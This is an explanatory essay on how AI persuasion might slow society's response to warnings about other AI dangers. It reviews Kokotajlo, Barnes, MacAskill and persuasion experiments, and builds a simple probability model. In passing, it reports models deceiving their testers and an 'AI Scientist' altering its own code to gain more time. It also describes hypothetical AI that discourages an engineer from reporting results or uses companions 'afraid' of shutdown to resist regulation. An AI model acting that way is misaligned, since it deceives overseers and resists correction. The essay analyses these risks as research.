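# AI persuasion and society's response to warnings about other AI dangers

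## What a warning interval is and what counts as persuasion

AI persuasion means changing people's beliefs or actions through words, images or speech that an AI system produces. Its familiar dangers, such as fraud and propaganda, are direct. Some writers on AI safety also claim that persuasion may matter most because it weakens the response to other AI dangers and so leaves people less time to act on them. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gave an early version of this claim.

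### Warnings and the time they leave

A warning is an observable sign, such as a test result, an incident or a disclosure, that an AI system is dangerous, or soon will be, in some risk domain. A risk domain is a class of AI danger that evaluators assess separately. Cyberattack, biological misuse and autonomy are examples, and persuasion is usually one too. Autonomy is a system's ability to pursue tasks without human direction. It bears on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, calls loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The warning interval is the time between a clear warning in a domain and the point after which nobody can prevent the harm.

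Suppose testers at an AI company find in January that a new model can break into a well-defended computer network with no human help. Only that company has such a model, but some rivals that publish their models for anyone to download are about a year behind. Once a comparable model is published, nobody can recall it, and any network that still lacks protection is vulnerable to anyone who runs it. The warning interval is the year before this happens, when network operators have to repair their weak points and governments have to decide whether to restrict the release of such models.

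The testers know the day the interval began but can only guess when it will end, since that depends on how fast the rivals move. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security policy assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a dangerous capability that catches governments unprepared does far more harm than building test facilities too early. It also recommends that security policy respond to demonstrations of capability before a model's release, whereas policy on jobs and wages can respond to economic effects once they are observed.

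"Warning" here is a broader term than "warning shot", which is common in the same literature. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a warning shot as a limited disaster, a "Chernobyl moment" that falls short of ending humanity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the phrase more loosely and discusses whether researchers could stage controlled scenarios that would convince people without hurting them. The January test counts as a warning even though it hurts nobody.

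Legal duties to report a danger often begin much later. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) found that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, mostly require companies to report incidents only after harm has occurred. For example, anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model, but SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. If the danger is irreversible, such a report may arrive after the interval has closed. The paper argues for reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the result. It cites as a precedent the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require countries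 to report even a single case of smallpox.

### Four stages of a response

Between the warning and an effective defence, four things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the sign.
2. People agree on what it means.
3. Someone with authority decides what to do.
4. The measure takes effect.

In the example, each stage of the response takes up part of the year. First, the testers notice that the model got into the network. Their managers, outside experts and officials then have to agree that the result is real and would carry over to networks outside the laboratory. A regulator or a chief executive orders a restriction. Operators install repairs, and model publishers either comply with the order or don't.

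*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. A Chinese standards body has adopted a similar framework for AI. These phases classify the work that agencies do, and they include no separate phase for the weeks when people argue over whether an alarm is genuine and who should act on it. The claim about persuasion applies mostly to those weeks.

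Agreeing and deciding depend entirely on human judgement, so both are open to persuasion. Noticing depends on it only partly. A computer log records an intrusion whatever anyone believes, but people choose which tests to run, read the logs and choose whether to report what they find. The last stage also depends only partly on judgement. A software repair works regardless of opinion once installed, but a legal restriction depends on people obeying and enforcing it, and a legislature can repeal it.

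Planning ahead can move many decisions out of the warning interval to an earlier, calmer time. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes current evaluation regimes as tripwires and argues that states need to know, well before a model crosses a threshold, who will act and with what authority, resources and expertise. The work on China's frontier safety policies similarly proposes that companies announce their tests, the capability level that triggers a stronger response, and the security measures for each level. Even with such commitments, someone must judge whether a test result has crossed the threshold, and the official named in the plan can still change her mind.

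### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Most AI researchers use "persuasion" to mean changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, honestly or not. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them good reasons.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, arrange the terms as nested categories. Influence is the widest and includes coercion. Persuasion is influence that appeals to a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist. It includes rational persuasion, which relies on open argument and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weak points in how people decide. Deception is manipulation through false beliefs. They distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation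 by how the person would regard the change afterwards. Someone convinced by good arguments understands why she changed her mind and stands by it, while someone who was manipulated feels "played", if she notices at all.

Some philosophers use "persuasion" only for honest argument. Jones and Bergen give three reasons for using the word more broadly. First, researchers need a word that covers both honest and dishonest argument but excludes force. Second, people and machines instructed to change someone's opinion in an experiment tend to mix good reasons with tricks, so experiments measure both together. Third, the broader use is already common in AI research.

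The second reason affects most of the evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, was designed to measure manipulation, but its main outcome is "persuasive efficacy", because a changed belief or action may come from fair arguments as well as manipulative ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as a single risk domain and counts any significant shift of opinion as success. On that measure, GPT-5.2 scored 82.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 98.8% in an experiment on reversing attitudes. The definition covers shifts in the opinions of other AI models as well as people, and the scores don't measure how honestly the models argued.

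### Why the line is hard to draw

Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it must be secret. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats concealment as central, with the system pursuing a goal that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation often operates covertly, and also counts using emotional weaknesses to get around a person's scrutiny. The difference matters for an open appeal to guilt, for example. Akbulut and colleagues include such appeals among eight manipulative cues, along with appeals to fear, false promises, social pressure and false urgency, none of which needs a hidden motive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion "contentious" in practice.

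Facts can also mislead. Jones and Bergen see "no bright line" where a speaker selects true facts to support a case. The company in the example might answer the January result by pointing out that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards. This is true and a good reason to expect less danger from the product on sale. But if the company also knows that outsiders can remove those safeguards in an afternoon and doesn't say so, people will reasonably disagree about whether its statement, though literally true, is manipulation.

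Influence that aims at healthier behaviour or better learning may still use manipulative means, as *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out. The same work raises the problem of influence with no identifiable human intention behind it. Ordinary definitions of lying require a speaker who disbelieves what he says and wants someone else to believe it, and researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all. Jones and Bergen describe two ways round this. One is to count any output that produces false beliefs as deception, which groups accidental errors with calculated falsehoods. The other is to look at behaviour and call deception strategic when a system can produce the true answer but selectively gives a false one, depending on its instructions or rewards. An official could be equally wrong about the network test because a chatbot made a mistake or because somebody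 deliberately misled him, but correcting the chatbot's errors would help only in the first case.

People judge unevenly even when they have a scoring scheme. *CogManip (2026)*, a test of manipulative behaviour in long conversations, collected scores for 1,680 dialogues from human annotators and an AI judge. Some annotators' scores ranged from 0 to 120, and members of the same group had different scoring habits, so the researchers had to put everyone's scores on a common scale before comparing them. The human and AI scores then correlated at 0.459. The paper takes this as strong support for the AI judge, but the two sets of scores share only about a fifth of their variation.

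Sorting persuasion by method also doesn't reliably predict its results. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They told one version to use manipulative cues and the other not to deceive. On public policy, an AI judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions changed beliefs and willingness to sign a petition on public policy about equally, and both did better than static cards with one-sided arguments. The instruction to manipulate did raise one measure of belief change in finance and one in health. Within conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change and attacks on an outside group with more, but these correlations don't show that a given cue caused the result.

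In judging how persuasion affects the time left after a warning, its outcome matters more than what it is called. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done to a person when someone tries to bypass their reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the attempt works and whether the change is bad for that person. An official who drops a restriction after hearing a selective but truthful argument loses as much time as one who does so because of a forgery. The definition of persuasion therefore has to include honest persuasion, even though a society that wants its officials to be open to argument has no reason to forbid it.

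### Persuasion as a risk factor

A risk factor makes other catastrophes more likely without being a catastrophe itself. High blood pressure is similarly dangerous mainly because it makes strokes and heart attacks more likely. Persuasion can be a risk factor and also do damage directly. The talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* mentions reported cases of suicide and fraud, and then calls influence over humans "foundational" to other threats, because a person persuaded by an AI system can be the weak link through which the system's weights leak or people lose control of it.

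The argument claims three routes from persuasion to a shorter warning interval.

Persuasion could weaken oversight by influencing the people and institutions that check AI systems and can restrict or stop them. An AI system might talk an engineer out of reporting an odd result, or a person might use one to mislead an inspector. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists weaker oversight among the possible harms of manipulation, since manipulative content could help AI systems evade it if people were losing control of them. In the example, the targets would be the testers, who might never report what they saw, and their managers.

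Distorted reading of warnings involves many more people, including officials, journalists, voters and anyone else who has to make sense of the test result. They may ask a chatbot what it means, or read articles and posts that a chatbot wrote, and come away thinking the danger is smaller or larger than it is. This can happen without anyone intending it. Distorted reading slows the agreement stage, which can fail because people hold the wrong belief or because they no longer trust any account of what happened.

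Organised opposition comes from people who may understand the warning but object to the response. They may have money at stake or sincerely think the measure is bad, and some may be right. AI systems could help them write to legislators, tailor messages to voters and keep a campaign going cheaply. In the example, the companies that publish their models could fight a restriction on downloads before the vote and, if they lost, press for its repeal in the remaining months.

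## The theoretical case that persuasion weakens other defences

The claim that persuasion could leave people less time to respond to other AI dangers comes from a short essay that Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute, posted online in 2020. He labelled it speculation. The essay reports no experiments, and later writers have mostly proposed mechanisms or raised doubts, so the case still rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

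### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo uses "persuasion tools" to mean any technology that helps someone change minds. His list includes programs that test messages on sample audiences, feeds that select what people read, chatbots trained to promote a view, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and advise the human persuader on what to try next. Most of these already existed in a weak form.

He thinks AI may improve such tools faster than people improve their defences. A persuader with records of millions of conversations can learn which approach works on which kind of person, while earlier propagandists had to learn from slow and noisy results. The tools don't need AI that matches humans at everything, so they could become effective well before such AI exists. The balance between persuasion and defence has also shifted before, arguably with the printing press and again with radio.

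Better persuasion tools then make society reason worse. Political and religious movements that have good tools would retain members better and recruit faster, and Kokotajlo expects members to use the tools on themselves too, to become more committed to what they already believe. Such a society is worse at noticing and solving problems, including those of AI safety and governance.

The final step in the argument is that anything that makes people slower to see and fix the problem has much the same effect as dangerous AI arriving sooner. This is because the time available to act ends when it becomes too late to prevent a catastrophe, which may be well before the catastrophe itself.

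This could happen in two ways, which the essay doesn't distinguish. First, people may waste part of the time they have. In the example of the model that broke into a network in January, legislators might spend the spring arguing over whether the test was genuine, but could still make up some of the delay by acting quickly in the summer. Second, the point of no return may come sooner, because a group that opposes any restriction has become so entrenched that no later warning can dislodge it, and acting quickly afterwards wouldn't help.

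Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve too, with a net decline in collective reasoning that would not be massive. He thought even a small decline was worth studying, because it would come just when society has large new problems to solve together. He put the chance that persuasion matters more than alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, at 5%. He also doubted that anyone could do much to prevent the decline.

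Kokotajlo's evidence that a decline had already begun was his impression that collective reasoning had worsened over about a decade of internet use, despite search engines and Wikipedia. One reader objected that writing and radio had at first served whoever monopolised them, but had become friendlier to the truth as more people used them. Kokotajlo replied that religious wars had followed printing and fascism had followed radio. Neither had measurements, and without them the historical analogy gives little support to either side.

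### Barnes on time and trust

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Beth Barnes, 2021) covers the same ground at much greater length. Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She began by observing that persuasion mostly fails. She found that propaganda's measurable effects were around one or two percentage points of vote share, though people's exposure was also small, often minutes of television a week. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

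Barnes's evolutionary argument is that people's ancestors gained both from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so we should not expect to find an easy trick that lets a stranger quickly change how someone acts on important matters. MKUltra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments, found none, although Barnes suspected that it was not run very well.

The argument covers short contact with people one has no reason to trust. Friends and spouses probably have much more influence because they have time and trust, but a campaign cannot provide that kind of relationship to every voter. Barnes thought the limit on persuasion was personal interaction time, and that AI could remove it without arguing any better than a person. She described three kinds of system and guessed how likely each was, given about $100 million of dedicated effort, to become technically possible at least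 a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods.

| Kind of system | What it achieves with about half the people who use it | Barnes's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it over other sources for the next few days, although they know it may lie and fake evidence | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they feel attached to it, and it affects their opinions as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would | 30% |
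| Assistant | It is right about daily matters they can check, so they rely on it for matters they can't and let it filter their news | 30% |

She called these numbers "very made-up". The assistant is the most relevant of the three to warnings. Users come to trust it on questions like train times and tax forms, then extend that trust to questions hardly any of them can check, such as whether a laboratory test result is alarming. This can happen even if nobody designed the assistant to persuade. Barnes expected that companies training systems on customer feedback would end up with systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already think.

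Barnes estimated that persuasion, as a problem separate from alignment, is perhaps a tenth the size of the standard alignment failures, in which a capable AI system pursues goals that its makers didn't intend. In the same report, she also estimated that society-wide persuasion would play a significant part in about a quarter of catastrophes of that general kind. The two figures are compatible because the first covers catastrophes that persuasion causes more or less by itself, while the second includes those it helps along. Barnes was unsure whether persuasion is best seen as a separate threat, an example of the difficulty of alignment, or a factor in how the world changes. The claim about lost time requires only that it be such a factor.

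She also described a point of no return specific to persuasion. Once very persuasive systems are common, the people who control them could take over any scheme for certifying that AI is truthful and use it for their own ends. Trustworthy assistants and filters would protect people who had adopted them before then. In one of her pessimistic scenarios, companies threatened with regulation use their companion products to make users feel sorry for a companion that is "afraid" of modification or shutdown.

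Kokotajlo replied in the comments that Barnes had concentrated on exotic possibilities and neglected duller ones that were bad enough. He imagined AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective by 2026, without any charming chatbots, and thought this world would already be dangerous, though he admitted he had only a simple model of why. Barnes's own report contains the best reason for caution about this argument. She thought that people who worried about a decline in public reasoning had mostly been wrong, so the worry should meet a higher standard of evidence. She also distinguished beliefs that guide what people do from beliefs they profess to show which group they belong to. The professed beliefs are probably easier to change, but changing them matters less.

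### Why faster change makes judgement scarcer

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To show why this is dangerous, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. People would still think and hold meetings at their normal speed, and institutions would keep to their usual timetables.

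Rapid progress could make persuasion more damaging even if nobody became better at it, which adds to Kokotajlo's argument. A dispute over whether a warning is genuine might take six months however fast technology is moving. That delay is tolerable if the danger is ten years away but ruinous if it is eight months away.

MacAskill and Moorhouse count "epistemic disruption", a large change in how people form beliefs, among the main challenges of such a period. They worry about persuasive arguments for false claims and about ideologies that AI has optimised to spread. They also worry that people will become stubborn in response and ignore important new truths that AI helps to discover. Yet they expect AI's effect on reasoning to be positive overall. AI fact-checkers and forecasters could earn trust through their track records, and AI advisers could discuss a hard question for as long as a user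 wanted. They assume that people in an open market will prefer honest models.

They differ from Barnes on that last assumption, and which view is right probably depends on the kind of question users ask. Users notice when an assistant gives bad directions and will stop using it, but they cannot easily tell when it is misleadingly reassuring about a danger that has never materialised. An assistant may even gain customers by giving reassuring answers that they like. Most warnings about new AI capabilities concern dangers that have not yet materialised.

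Even if the optimists are right about the eventual outcome, MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI able to disrupt collective reasoning may well arrive before AI that can help govern the disruption. They also expect success to be correlated across challenges, since a society that uses AI to reason better should make fewer mistakes about weapons or the concentration of power. Kokotajlo makes the converse point, that a society that reasons worse is more likely to mishandle its other challenges. By 2026, AI's effect on collective reasoning had become a research topic in its own right. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026), a paper by thirty researchers, treats damage to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs as a risk of advances in AI.

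### Distrust without deception

Persuasive AI could also slow society's response to other dangers without deceiving anyone. People who expect skilled manipulation may protect themselves by discounting every clever argument, and true warnings often come as arguments. Kokotajlo's essay opens with another writer's suggestion that most people may already do this, ignoring elaborate reasoning and looking for signs that the speaker is on their side.

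*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper by a Cambridge philosopher in *Philosophy & Technology*, considers AI that is super-persuasive but not super-truthful, meaning that it argues far better than any human but is not reliably right. The author thinks AI this persuasive will arrive within our lifetimes, and that it could plausibly lack truthfulness because of technical difficulties in training. An expert who commented on recent persuasion studies for Science Media Centre Spain saw the same combination in today's models, because the techniques that make them most persuasive systematically lower their accuracy.

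The paper argues that if such systems are common, people lose their justification for beliefs they form through argument. Philosophers call this "undercutting defeat", which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. For example, someone who learns that a witness took money can no longer rely much on the testimony, even though it may still be true.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this could affect a warning. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. She knows from experience that a convincing alarm reaches her desk 90% of the time when a danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, hearing one should raise her estimate to 50%:

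0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Now suppose AI makes convincing alarms so cheap to write that one arrives 60% of the time even when nothing is wrong. The same alarm should now raise her estimate only to about 14%:

0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

The official believes nothing false and is right to be less impressed by the warning, but if the danger is real, she will act later than she would have before. She can avoid this delay by finding evidence that is hard to fake. If her own staff can rerun the test on the model, it no longer matters how many eloquent warnings are circulating. Distrust should therefore do the most harm where outsiders can't check the warning, for example because only one company has the model.

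Robin McKenna, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, is less worried about whether it is rational to believe AI. In *Sophistry on steroids?* he argues that being persuaded by good reasons is not irrational merely because a machine produced them. Machines make things up, but humans also lie and make mistakes, so he sees no special reason to discount AI unless it is far less reliable than people. This is a fair answer to blanket distrust of AI, but a weaker answer to the worry raised in the Cambridge paper, because McKenna deliberately sets aside bad actors and considers people who use AI to argue for what they really believe. The official faces a flood of alarms that people can send without believing them.

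McKenna also describes a political source of distrust. He imagines public health officials using persuasive AI to encourage vaccination. People who doubt the vaccine will also object to the method and may campaign against it, making the technology itself politically contested. A government that used chatbots to spread a true warning about AI could face similar opposition, perhaps stronger, because critics could accuse it of using the danger it was warning about.

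The evidence on whether people do become harder to reach is thin and mixed. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved in a debate were more critical of the arguments. But *Just the Facts* (2026) found no detectable weakening of an AI's effect when some participants were told outright that it would try to talk them out of a conspiracy belief. Where the AI offers relevant facts, a warning label alone doesn't seem to make people stop listening. Neither result covers the theory's main subject, how people behave after clever arguments have repeatedly misled them for years.

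### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case needs all of the following:

1. AI improves persuasion more than it improves people's defences against persuasion.
2. This happens early enough to affect how people respond to other AI dangers.
3. As a result, people agree more slowly on what a warning means, or decide less well what to do about it.
4. Agreeing and deciding take up enough of the response that a delay there delays the whole.
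5. The point after which nobody can prevent the harm does not move back to make up for the delay.

If these claims are true, people have less usable time after a warning. Lost time would be the main harm of persuasion only if it also mattered more than fraud, propaganda and the other direct harms, and none of these writers tries to measure that. Kokotajlo's 5% and Barnes's quarter compare persuasion with alignment failure, not lost time with the direct harms.

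The second premise, about timing, looks stronger than it did when Barnes wrote. She reasoned that persuasion might come years before strategic planning because it needs only short plans and because developers can get quick feedback by paying people to talk to a system and then asking what they think. If strategic AI came first or soon after, persuasion would be just one of its tools. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) have since reported AI systems that out-persuaded professional canvassers and champion debaters (described in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*). The other premises are more open to dispute.

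### Are people too hard to persuade?

McKenna's main reason for scepticism is close to Barnes's evolutionary argument. People look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart, which psychologists call epistemic vigilance. Mass persuasion therefore tends to have small effects, and he thinks future technology may never overcome this. Writing about models up to GPT-4, he judged AI roughly as persuasive as humans and doubted that it would ever be much better. The results with canvassers and debaters count against that doubt. They don't refute his broader point that mass persuasion has small effects, because AI could beat other persuaders and still change minds only slightly. Landes (2026) still describes current models as changing beliefs "in small but significant ways".

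One good reply, from Barnes, is that vigilance protects people against strangers, and an assistant that has been useful for a year is no longer a stranger. Her report doesn't settle the empirical question of whether trust built up on small matters carries over to large ones.

The other reply is that it takes less persuasion to delay a restriction than to change people's minds about AI. An opponent doesn't have to convince anyone that AI is safe, only keep some legislators unsure until the session ends. A response fails if any of its stages fails, so its opponents need to hold up only one. Kokotajlo made a related point about effect size, that a tool that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal without being anything like mind control. A small average effect can matter a great deal, but mainly when a vote is close.

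### Do rival persuaders cancel out?

Kokotajlo doubted that each side's gains from AI persuasion tools would cancel out, because some groups will have better tools than others. He thought it possible but unlikely that the tools would make the truth win more often, since about two decades of widespread internet use don't seem to have had that effect. He suggested, though, that people might bring this about in particular settings by fixing the rules of debate.

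Truth can be expected to win only if it has some advantage when both sides argue well. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments that found such an advantage, but only among people who were already confident of the right answer. The advantage was smaller for AI than for human persuaders, which might mean that it shrinks as persuaders improve. When listeners were unsure, AI systems arguing for falsehoods were as persuasive as those arguing for truths. This is a problem for warnings about new capabilities, because most people have no settled view of them.

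Even if all users had equal access, the suppliers would still have power. Hackenburg and colleagues, in a passage that Techdirt quotes, note that the companies that build the best systems can decide which positions their models will argue for. This is also McKenna's chief concern. He thinks of public debate as a "marketplace of arguments", which works well when it offers a fair sample of the good arguments on each side. Only a few companies can afford to build the leading models, and even with good intentions they could fill the market with arguments for positions they favour. They have a direct interest in how people respond to AI warnings, because the restrictions under discussion would fall on them. That interest doesn't always lead them to oppose the warnings. Companies publish many of the warnings themselves, and a company with strong safety measures might welcome rules that burden its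 rivals.

Cheap persuasion could also help the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues expect falling costs to benefit groups with few resources, which could include a small safety organisation or a lone whistleblower with a true and unwelcome finding. The net effect on what people believe is therefore uncertain, but it is easier to guess that responses would slow down. Even if two well-equipped sides cancel each other out and leave opinion where it was, officials and journalists still have to work through what both produce, and existing policy stays in force in the meantime.

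### Would warnings go unheeded anyway?

Perhaps society wouldn't have used the time that persuasion takes away. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue something close to this in *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They name the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed in 2022 for claiming that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and others correctly dismiss it because the technology isn't yet dangerous. When the danger later becomes real, people find it hard to raise the subject again because everyone remembers it as foolish.

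They list signs that people once said would count as warnings. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses and obtaining nuclear codes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the researchers testing them. An automated "AI Scientist" made by the company Sakana tried to change its own code to give itself more time. They say the world did nothing in response, which is exaggerated, but none of these events led to change on the scale they think necessary. They don't expect any single event to be clear enough to bring about that change.

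If they are right, the fourth premise is doubtful, because persuasion can only reduce a response that would otherwise have happened. Suppose a government was already going to ignore the January test until the rivals published their models. A campaign of AI-written articles that made it more confident in ignoring the test would then have done no harm.

One reply is that persuasion can contribute to habituation. Dismissing an alarm is a judgement, and a chatbot trained on many articles mocking the last alarm could easily supply reasons to dismiss the next one. AI could also increase the number of premature alarms. Lemoine came to his view by talking to LaMDA, so a persuasive chatbot helped cause the false alarm that gave the effect its name. In the official's calculation, each false alarm raises the share of alarms she expects to hear when nothing is wrong.

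But if inertia is the real obstacle, persuasion is one of the few things that might overcome it, a hopeful possibility that advocates of the argument tend to overlook. A patient, well-informed system that explains to a bored committee why this year's test differs from last year's false alarm would add to the usable time. Kokotajlo's conclusion assumes that society would have responded reasonably well without the new tools. Someone who expects the Lemoine effect to weaken that response anyway should expect less harm from the tools and more benefit.

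How much a delay matters also depends on which stage is slow. Most of the time needed for a software repair may go on technical work, which public argument hardly slows, whereas most of the time needed for a law or an international agreement goes on negotiating and deciding. The strength of the fifth premise also varies. It is strongest where an irreversible event ends the interval, such as the publication of a dangerous model that nobody can recall. It is weaker where the end depends on how fast rival companies move, since persuasion might also convince them to slow down.

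### The public and the people who decide

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating two targets of persuasion. One is the mass public, where persuasion has small effects on many people, most of whom pay little attention, hear rival messages and have some existing loyalty. Vigilance and competition both work fairly well as defences here. A mass campaign also has to influence policy indirectly, through elections, polls and what legislators think their voters want.

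*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) argues that AI can make institutions less faithful in how they process and respond to what the public tells them. For example, a flood of machine-written letters could persuade a legislator that voters oppose a restriction on AI without changing any voter's mind. Measurements of how much AI shifts public opinion would miss this effect.

The response to a warning may instead depend on a few people, such as the testers who saw the result, an executive, or a minister and her advisers. A persuader would need only a few conversations to reach them, and nobody else may be present to offer a rebuttal. The decision-makers' own AI assistants could also influence them over months without anyone intending it. But such people often know the subject, and the experiments on truth and falsehood suggest that confidence in the right answer gives some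 protection. They also have staff whose job is to find flaws in what they hear. Averages from thousands of online volunteers don't show whether these protections outweigh the risks.

A persuader's chance of blocking action also depends on how many officials must approve it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a persuader has an independent 2% chance of convincing each official not to act on a warning. If five officials must all approve a measure, the chance of blocking it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. If any one of the five can trigger the measure alone, the persuader has to convince all of them, and the chance is 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. A body that can act on any single member's alarm is therefore very hard to talk out of acting, but it will also act on more false alarms.

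The second figure depends on the five officials deciding independently. In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside warn that if machines hold most persuasive power, people's beliefs may come to correlate closely with the machines' beliefs. If all five officials ask the same assistant what the test result means, one mistaken or slanted answer could reach them all, and the chance of all five failing to act could be close to the chance of one failing.

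## A simple model of how persuasion shortens a warning interval

The five premises imply that persuasion shortens the warning interval, but they don't establish by how much, or whether it does so by the same amount for every kind of danger. A small model with invented inputs helps with both questions. Its results illustrate how the argument works and are not real-world estimates.

The model has two quantities. The first, p, is the chance each month that someone with authority adopts an adequate response, given that nobody has done so yet. It combines noticing, agreeing and deciding in one number. The second, W, is the length of the warning interval in months. The chance that a month passes without a response is 1 − p, so the chance of responding in time is:

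1 − (1 − p)^W

Suppose p is 0.2 and the interval lasts six months. The chance that all six months pass without a response is 0.8^6, or 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of responding in time. If persuasion halves p to 0.1, the chance of responding in time falls to 47%. If the interval lasts 24 months, halving p only reduces that chance from 99.5% to 92%. In the example of the model that broke into a network in January, with rivals a year behind, the chance falls from 93% to 72%.

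Researchers already use this kind of formula for the danger itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats an irreversible loss of human control over AI as a hazard, meaning a chance per month that it happens now if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 0.12 over a year gives about 11%. The same formula applies to responding in time, with a monthly hazard of −ln(1 − p), which is about 0.22 for p = 0.2.

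### The effective interval

The effective warning interval is the undisturbed interval that would give the same chance of responding in time as the real, disturbed one. Call it E, and write p′ for the monthly chance once persuasion has disturbed it. The two chances are equal when (1 − p)^E = (1 − p′)^W. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

E = W × ln(1 − p′) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and p′ = 0.1, the ratio of logarithms is 0.47, so a six-month warning interval is equivalent to 2.8 undisturbed months and a 24-month interval to 11.3. Both domains lose the same proportion of their time, but the probability of safety falls by 27 percentage points with the short interval and by less than 8 with the long one.

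The loss is smaller when the interval is very short, because people had little chance of responding in time anyway. With only one month, that chance falls from 20% to 10%. For these values of p, the loss is greatest at a little over six months, so the six-month example is close to the worst case. In general, persuasion that halves p does the most damage when people would otherwise have had about a three in four chance of responding in time.

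The six-month and 24-month intervals are guesses, and other writers have had to guess too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI development, uses a scenario in which rapid AI progress takes 18 months at full speed and the follower is six months behind the leader. It takes both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and warns that they aren't estimates of national capabilities. In this section's model, an 18-month interval gives a 98% chance of responding in time, or 85% if p is halved.

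The formula also treats W as a fixed deadline, although the testers in the example could only guess when their interval would end. Suppose instead that the interval has the same chance of closing each month, with an average length of W. The chance that the response comes before the interval closes is then the response's hazard divided by the sum of the hazards of the response and the closing. If the interval averages six months, halving p lowers this chance from 57% to 39%. If it averages 24 months, the same halving lowers it from 84% to 72%.

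So an average of two years protects much less than a guaranteed two years, because some intervals end early. The effective interval still shrinks in the same proportion as before. The truth may lie between these two cases if danger rises as AI improves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range it covers, though its calibration is also explicitly illustrative.

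### When persuasion helps

The formula also allows p′ to be higher than p. If persuasion raises the monthly chance to 0.3, because a clear explanation convinces a hesitant minister, six months are equivalent to 9.6 months at p, and the chance of responding in time rises from 74% to 88%.

Research on conflict prevention gives a reason to take this case seriously. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, ask when warnings of violent conflict abroad persuade foreign-policy makers to pay attention and act. In this view, people who warn are trying to persuade, and a true warning can fail because it is unpersuasive. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, argue that earlier work put too much weight on political will and treated the warning itself as unproblematic. PeaceLab's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) makes a similar criticism about the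 coronavirus pandemic and says that expert warners also need to do better.

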